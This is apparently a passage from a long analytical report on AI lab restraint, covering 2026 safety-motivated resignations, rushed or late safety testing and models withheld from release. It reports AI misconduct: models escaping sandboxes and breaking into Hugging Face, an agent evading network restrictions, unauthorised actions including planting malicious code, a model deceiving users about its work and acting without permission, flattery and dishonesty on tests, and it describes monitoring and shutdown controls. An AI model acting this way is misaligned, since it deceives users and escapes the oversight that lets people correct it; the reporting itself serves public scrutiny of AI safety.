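Jacob Coxon was much plainer when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic for only four months. His research was on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was helping to make the models more capable rather than working on a safety team.

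Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the labs, though not fake, and thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

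Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he doesn't seem to have put a probability on it. The figure that circulated with his warning, more than 10% within the next decade, was the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and replied to Coxon in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's statement that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He rates the danger from current models as low and worries about later systems that improve themselves, according to Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all*.

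Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules, and in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. His resignation is therefore much stronger evidence of what a well-placed insider expected than of what Anthropic had done.

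Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested, so advertising is a poor explanation of his behaviour, although he did still own shares in OpenAI. Sceptics often treat such warnings as advertising, arguing that a company looks more valuable if its product seems dangerously powerful.

In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this was no longer good enough for systems as capable as those it was building. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted labs to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought they couldn't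 take enough care while the company rushed from one launch to the next. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

### How many people have left?

A few famous resignations can look like a mass departure, so it helps to count how many people left. The best count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. Losing nearly half the group within a year is a lot, even allowing for ordinary turnover. But the number is one critic's estimate, and he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. It also leaves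 out the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of current models rather than future systems.

No comparable public count seems to exist for later years, or for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Figures on how fast the labs' safety teams have grown are also missing, so nobody can say whether the labs have fewer people working on safety than before. A lab that hires twenty safety researchers in a year and loses five can end the year with a stronger team, even if all five departures bring bad press.

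Researchers also leave for reasons other than safety. At least seven left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, the blogger 不懂经 (2026) summarised *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, but others objected to military work or thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Many had known about the dangers when they joined but had since lost trust in the companies' leaders.

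Publicity is an even worse measure than a list of names. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon was the most junior of the three. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mainly to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres during 2026, and partly to repetition, which makes a widely shared claim seem more plausible. He counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. Five in more than three years shows a recurring complaint, but it doesn't establish that people are leaving faster.

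### Leaving and threatening to leave

Resignations can make a lab less cautious. The most worried people have the strongest reason to leave, so those who remain are, on average, more comfortable with racing. The next worried employee then has fewer allies and more reason to leave. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most of its employees think and on their incentives, and that it is therefore no surprise when a lab concludes that humanity would be better off if it won the race. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI.

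Anthropic doesn't fit this account perfectly. Hubinger and his colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton all backed Coxon's warning in public, but stayed. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether it was a reason to stop working on AI. A lab could therefore keep plenty of frightened researchers while losing the ones who would refuse to train the next model.

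The threat of leaving can have the opposite effect. Few people know how to train a frontier model and rivals will pay a great deal for them, so a lab has good reason to give them what they want. OpenAI's staff used the threat successfully in 2023, but they acted together and had a job offer from Microsoft. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 had neither advantage. Kokotajlo said that their departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

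Resigning also puts pressure on a lab only if the lab needs the researcher. A lab can train its next model without a team that studies superintelligence, and closing the team may even free some chips. Leike's resignation did not get his team its computing power, and OpenAI shut the team down. Pretraining researchers are in a much stronger position, because a lab can't build its next model without them. Coxon urged other researchers to stop putting their heads down and "call for different conditions", which amounts to asking them to use that position. More than 1,100 lab employees had signed an open letter in July 2026 in favour of pacing, but they addressed it to the US government and did not threaten to stop work.

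Employees also lose their bargaining power once they leave, and they may take their skills to a competitor. The best example is Anthropic, whose founders' departure deprived OpenAI of some of its more cautious people and added another company to the race.

Resignations may have more effect through public pressure than through bargaining inside the lab. Within about a week of Coxon's post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Coxon probably made it harder for the companies to stay silent, but they had already begun to speak. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had voiced alarm a few days before Coxon resigned, and over the summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)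 reported that only hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast.

### What staff feared in November 2026

Warnings from people who still work at the labs are in some ways more informative than resignations, because they come from the people who would have to carry out a lab's decisions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. Some believed the technical problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

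OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson wrote that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose pretraining the company had delayed to allow for more security work. A delay to training is better evidence than a promise, though how much better depends on how long the delay lasted and what Anthropic gave up by waiting.

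The interviews suggest that a pivotal act would be hard to carry out, although two dozen anonymous sources can't establish what thousands of employees think, and people with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters. Employees who suspect their executives of putting profit first would have little reason to trust them with a decision to disable rival labs. They would also be likely to leak the plan, since some told a journalist how their employers' unreleased models behaved in internal tests. They don't seem to have leaked weights or training methods, which the labs may guard much better, but a rival or a government would need only a credible report that a lab was preparing an attack to respond to it.

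## Releases with shortened or unpublished safety testing

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, complained that the company did "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. Complaints like his can be checked against the record of particular releases. Several times a year, a lab decides how long to test a model, so these decisions are also the most frequent evidence of whether labs show restraint.

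Critics often fail to distinguish between testing a model too little, publishing the results late, and releasing a model that does harm. Google seems to have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch but published its report late. OpenAI ran its usual checks on a GPT-4o update but still had to withdraw it within days.

| Release | Competition | Testing and disclosure | What the lab had promised | What went wrong |
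|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), 13 May 2024 | Google's developer conference began the next day | One week of tests for catastrophic risks; full report in August | Rigorous safety tests of new models | Staff complained of pressure; no known catastrophic misuse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 25 March 2025 | Several labs' newest models, no single product | Six-page report after three weeks, a longer one in June | A safety report for each major new model | Critics alleged broken promises; no known harm |
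| GPT-4o update (OpenAI), 24–25 April 2025 | No particular product | Usual tests, but none for flattery | Published guidance against flattering users | The model flattered users and encouraged rash decisions |
| Grok 4 (xAI), 9 July 2025 | The leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | No report at launch; the eventual one bears the date 20 August | Disclosure of capabilities and risk assessments | The model looked up Elon Musk's opinions and repeated an offensive meme |
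| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day | Report at launch; dispute over missing safeguards | Extra safeguards for models with dangerous abilities | A watchdog alleged a breach of the law; no known harm |

### Less time for testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework. Scaling policies are published rules that require stronger safeguards, or a halt, at stated levels of AI capability. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that, according to three people familiar with the tests, safety staff felt pressed to hurry to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

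A member of the preparedness team gave the paper a milder account. He agreed that the tests took a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI also held back some features, and that summer it postponed the model's voice mode for further safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

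The fallback plan makes the haste look less reckless than the party does, but it also shows how firmly OpenAI held to the launch date. Even if a result was alarming, OpenAI planned to change the product and keep the date. The team had to warn the advisers who review its results that they would have little time. Its representative said that afterwards they told themselves, "Let's not do it again."

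OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had allowed less. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they now had days for evaluations that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and found some of its dangers only after two months. They had days to test o3, a much more capable model that OpenAI was about to release. One tester called this reckless and said "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

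Two of the complaints were about method. Testers sometimes worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that is still being trained, so their results might not hold for the version customers received. OpenAI had also committed to specialised misuse tests that involve fine-tuning, or giving a model extra training on a subject such as biology to see how dangerous a determined person could make it. Without this step, a new model can look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models.

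OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is partly reasonable, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated testing works less well for dangers that nobody has written a question about, and those are the ones that months of use are most likely to reveal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple tools. It expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

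Outside testers have since had better access in at least one case. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version without its usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning, although OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this because the US government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, so the delay in wider release is poor evidence of the lab's own restraint.

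In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the institute had reported trouble with the previous model only weeks earlier. Its researchers had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 used the same underlying model with more restrictions. The decision therefore removed an independent check on a model the public was about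 to use, when Anthropic could still have acted on the findings before release.

### Late reports

Google promised three times to publish safety information about models like Gemini 2.5 Pro: at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code that October, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It launched the model without a safety report, while claiming to lead common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page summary three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

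Google said in its defence that it had tested the model before release and that the release was only a "preview", with full documentation to come when the final version was ready. But members of the public were already using the preview. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent checks by AISI. Google's statement was accurate but easy to misread, since TIME established that Google had given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

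xAI took longer still. At the launch of Grok 4 Musk called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI had made the Seoul promise too, but it released the model with no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears a date six weeks after the launch.

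Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and said he wasn't speaking as a competitor, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. OpenAI's own record was mixed. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared almost three months after the model. OpenAI also published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks late, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model.

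A late report is weaker evidence of recklessness than a shortened test, since a lab can test carefully and write slowly, but it is a bigger problem for coordination. If rivals agreed to release nothing that failed certain tests, each would want to see the others' results before deciding whether to keep to the agreement, and a competitor that waited six weeks for them could lose customers. Publishing also takes little work once the tests are done, so labs that publish late under ordinary commercial pressure would need a much stronger reason, such as a legal deadline, to publish embarrassing results on time.

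Publishing a result also doesn't mean that a lab will act on it. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI issued a safety policy in August 2025 and almost immediately violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The policy set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie in a particular honesty test, and by xAI's own figures, Grok Code Fast 1 lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant.

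The 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity danger, was also about what a published rule required. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog The Midas Project, argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. A California law requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, so The Midas Project was alleging that OpenAI released the model illegally.

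OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that this model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and expert opinion. Its judgment may well have been right, but a company that wanted to ship a product interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour, based on an ability it could not measure well. The Midas Project says companies usually don't keep commitments that conflict with a launch. The group looks for violations, so its cases aren't a fair sample of releases.

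### Harm after release

The best-documented harm came from the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, because OpenAI published its own investigation. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Together with other changes, the new signal seems to have weakened the one that had limited flattery. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

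Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no formal test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update based on those results. It later called that decision "the wrong call", and it began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

Another month of the same tests would probably have missed the problem too. OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to evidence that users were pleased. This is discouraging because the first sign of a seriously misaligned system might also be a tester's vague unease. OpenAI responded well, promising that such concerns could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also returned all users to the old model within about a day, but a lab could not count on that remedy if the system could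 resist shutdown.

The day before xAI launched Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Because Grok 4 wasn't responsible, the incident is less relevant to its testing than it first appears. Grok 4 had milder faults. It searched for Musk's views before answering some political questions, and when users asked for its surname, it searched the web and repeated the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI adjusted the model's instructions to stop this. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, for customers of its cloud service, warns that the model did worse on safety tests than others Microsoft sells there. Competent testers could have found the surname fault in an afternoon, but it isn't known whether xAI missed these problems or saw them and launched anyway.

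The other releases in the table led to complaints about procedure but no known disaster. This is weak evidence that hurried releases are safe. If each had a 1% chance of being catastrophic, ten in a row would still pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic is the best counterexample. In mid-February 2025, senior safety staff warned Dario Amodei that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons. The release was days away, rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg reported this in May 2025 in *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative*.

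The staff offered to work through the night, finish the tests in 72 hours and keep to the schedule. Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." They spent almost a week on the tests, with help from outside biosecurity experts, and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. If the model had given significant help to someone with basic technical knowledge, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would have required stronger safeguards. Until those were ready, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it off the market.

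Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the model came out "a little later than expected", and Amodei called the delay "painful". The article doesn't give the original release date, but the length of the tests suggests a delay of days rather than weeks. Anthropic's sales were then running at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or roughly $20 million to $40 million a week, and it could keep selling its older models during the delay. The financial cost was therefore probably small.

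Much of the account comes from Amodei, who benefits from it. The tests also cleared the model, so he never had to decide whether to withhold one he believed was dangerous. But he turned down an easy way to keep to the launch date, even though his own staff supported it, whereas OpenAI's leaders had kept to their launch date for GPT-4o.

### From small stakes to large ones

A pessimist can argue from these cases that a lab unwilling to spend an extra week testing a chatbot won't spend a year testing a system that could put it permanently ahead of everyone else. The time a lab needs to make its system trustworthy, *S* in the condition for a pivotal act, might be months or years, whereas some testers of OpenAI's models had days to do their work.

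The usual reply is that labs scale their care to the danger. OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and OpenAI later judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold in every category of severe risk it tracked. When OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasiveness before release, an outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this seemed reasonable, because the risk is vaguer than that of biological weapons and harder to test for. Testing every model as though it might cause a catastrophe would take staff away from testing the dangerous ones. On this view, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case is to be expected, since Anthropic slowed down once somebody raised a grave danger. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, reported in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), fits the same pattern.

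This reply has considerable merit, and it makes hurried tests of weak models less damning. But a lab learns how dangerous a model is largely by testing it. OpenAI's assurance that o3 was below the threshold rested partly on the tests that critics considered too short. Brief initial testing is enough only if it reliably identifies the models that need longer testing, and some of GPT-4's dangers took more than two months to appear.

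Up to 2025, OpenAI also spent less time testing its models as they became far more capable. Testing time fell from months for GPT-4 to days for o3. A person who was then testing o3 told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, according to Windows Central. Automation may have made up some of the difference, but the greater danger evidently did not lead OpenAI to test for longer.

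A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance that another week of testing uncovers a serious fault, *H* the harm, as the lab's leaders value it, of releasing the model with that fault, and *C* the cost of a week's delay. The lab will keep testing if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Optimists expect the harm a lab risks by shortening safety testing to grow as models become more dangerous. The competitive loss from delaying a release also grows, because a lead in more powerful AI is worth more. In the situation that a pivotal act requires, that loss would be enormous, and leaders who thought their rivals careless could count delay itself as a danger to the world. The releases from 2024 to early 2026 show that labs often gave competition more weight when the risk of harm looked small, but they can't show which concern would prevail when both were huge.

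Internal deployment, a lab's use of a model for its own work, comes closer to that situation, since a lab's own researchers often have its strongest models before anyone else. The evidence here is mixed. OpenAI accepts a 20% overhead in computing power for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But in *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is a judgement, not a count, and outsiders have little means of checking it. A lab preparing a pivotal act would also run its system internally, so there would be no launch to prompt a safety report and no customers to notice faults.

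## Models held back from release

In 2026, Anthropic restricted its most capable model to a small group of organisations, and OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its launch. OpenAI also twice stopped training its best systems. These decisions are the strongest evidence so far that a lab will make a real sacrifice for safety. However, some of them kept a model from the public while leaving it available to the lab's own researchers, which a lab preparing a pivotal act would also do.

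### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a coherent page of text, but published only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy. OpenAI wasn't selling models yet, so it gave up little by waiting nine months. Many researchers thought it had exaggerated the danger.

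Anthropic gave up more in 2022 by holding back its chatbot, Claude. It had a working version by that summer but used it for safety research and didn't release it, partly for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and gained an enormous lead in users. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

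A rival gained more plainly in this case than in any of the others. Anthropic probably didn't know how much it was giving up, since even OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a research preview. Its restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI had a similar product and was willing to release it. Both episodes fit Yudkowsky's claim that a leader who holds back only delays what somebody else will do.

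### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. Anthropic described it as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing code, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling commercially.

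Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium it assembled to strengthen important software against such abilities. Its members include Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The AI vendor WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying it did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to eventually let customers use models of the same class safely.

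The restriction lasted less than three months. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic still limited a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

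Anthropic probably lost a moderate amount by waiting. It charged Glasswing's members $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It therefore earned something from the model throughout, and it had other models to sell. Rivals may have won some customers in the meantime, but they don't seem to have overtaken Anthropic technically. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the new models went straight to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests.

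This is decent evidence of restraint, because Anthropic withheld a model that customers wanted. It then added safeguards that make the public version refuse some work people would pay for. Scarcity can be good advertising, and Anthropic might have struggled to supply such a large model to everyone, but neither explains the safeguards.

### OpenAI's halts in training

OpenAI went further that summer by pausing some of its training as well as delaying a release. In July, several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, while it strengthened its security. The pause lasted two weeks and covered some of the training for Astra, its next flagship model, according to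 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its scaling policy. It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model's release because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

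By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run only on 28 August, more than five weeks after it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. It was still holding back some smaller experiments. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers.

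OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security and alignment. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said in a later post that its decision to pause training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind.

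Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause at the time. Days before OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, which made a delay awkward for either. Yet OpenAI doesn't seem to have fallen far behind. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the delayed model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones.

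A second halt followed almost at once, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This escape was much less serious than the one in July, so the eleven-day halt suggests that OpenAI's first pause was more than a reaction to bad publicity.

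OpenAI's two halts to training add up to about 25 days. Training keeps a lab ahead, so halting it is a better test of restraint than delaying any product. But 25 days is a small fraction of the time a pivotal act would require. The shortest lead Yudkowsky imagined was three months, and OpenAI used the halts mostly to repair the containment of models it already had, which is only a first step toward making a far stronger system trustworthy.

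OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would make such halts easier to justify. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Staff who want to continue a run would have to make the case that it is safe, so those who want to stop it would no longer have to prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI treats a full safety case, of the kind regulators expect in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards, so the rule's effect depends on how much evidence OpenAI accepts in the meantime.

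### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Zeff (2026) first reported this in the *Wall Street Journal*, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse in two respects. It was more deceptive with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

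Jain said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also quotes her as wanting development to be safe whether a model stays inside the company or reaches users.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next model by only a month or two, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the meantime it could sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old when the cancellation became public. OpenAI had already paid to train the cancelled model, but it could presumably reuse much of what it had learned. Rivals did not have to compete with a newer OpenAI model during the delay, and nobody outside the company knows how many customers it lost as a result.

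The case is a little weaker than the headlines suggested. An assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and businesses might have stopped trusting it with their files. Commercial interest and safety therefore favored much the same decision, which wasn't true of Mythos Preview. OpenAI also abandoned only this one release. It told Zeff that it would turn to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

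Still, OpenAI's leaders gave up a launch date in 2026, after keeping to the one for GPT-4o in 2024. That is an improvement, whatever their motives.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned to Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a model for security reasons, which is restraint at an even earlier stage. The statement does not identify the model or give the length of the delay, its cost or its effect on Anthropic's position against rivals.

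If the delay was long, it could be the best case, because a lab that postpones pretraining gains only time and has no new model to sell or use in its own research. A delay of a few days would be ordinary scheduling.

Anthropic said it delayed to improve security, which protects the public from a model that might escape or be stolen and misused, but also protects Anthropic from thieves who would give its work to a competitor. A lab that wanted to preserve its lead for a pivotal act would have excellent reasons to do the same. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic can put off a large investment when its leaders see a need, but it is poor evidence of what they would do if safety and competitive advantage conflicted.

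### Withholding a model and slowing down

A lab can hold back at several points, and the effect on its lead differs a great deal.

| What the lab holds back | What it gives up | What it can still do | Likely effect on its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Sales, reputation and feedback from users | Use the model for its own research | None, or a longer lead |
| Internal use | The model's help with research and programming | Study the model in isolation | A shorter lead than if staff used it |
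| Training | Time, if rivals continue | Improve safety with existing models | A shorter lead |

Suppose an unreleased model lets a lab's researchers work 20% faster. Research that would have taken ten months then takes a little over eight, and the lab reaches its next model about seven weeks early. If it uses that model to go faster still, the gain grows. Rivals can't test the hidden model, learn from its answers or be sure it exists. The lab also has more chips for research because it isn't using them to serve millions of customers.

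Lost sales give a lab a reason to release a model. Revenue pays for chips, and investors may not fund a company indefinitely for a model they can't see in use. But over a few months, a rich lab could easily gain more from using the model privately than it lost in sales.

A pivotal act would start with one lab holding a system that others can't match and may not know about. How a lab uses its models internally is therefore important evidence, and OpenAI has provided some.

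OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that OpenAI regards internal deployment as a major change in risk. An internally deployed model can reach the internet, employees' Slack messages, and OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI monitors all its frontier models' activity at this stage. For research, it has also built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

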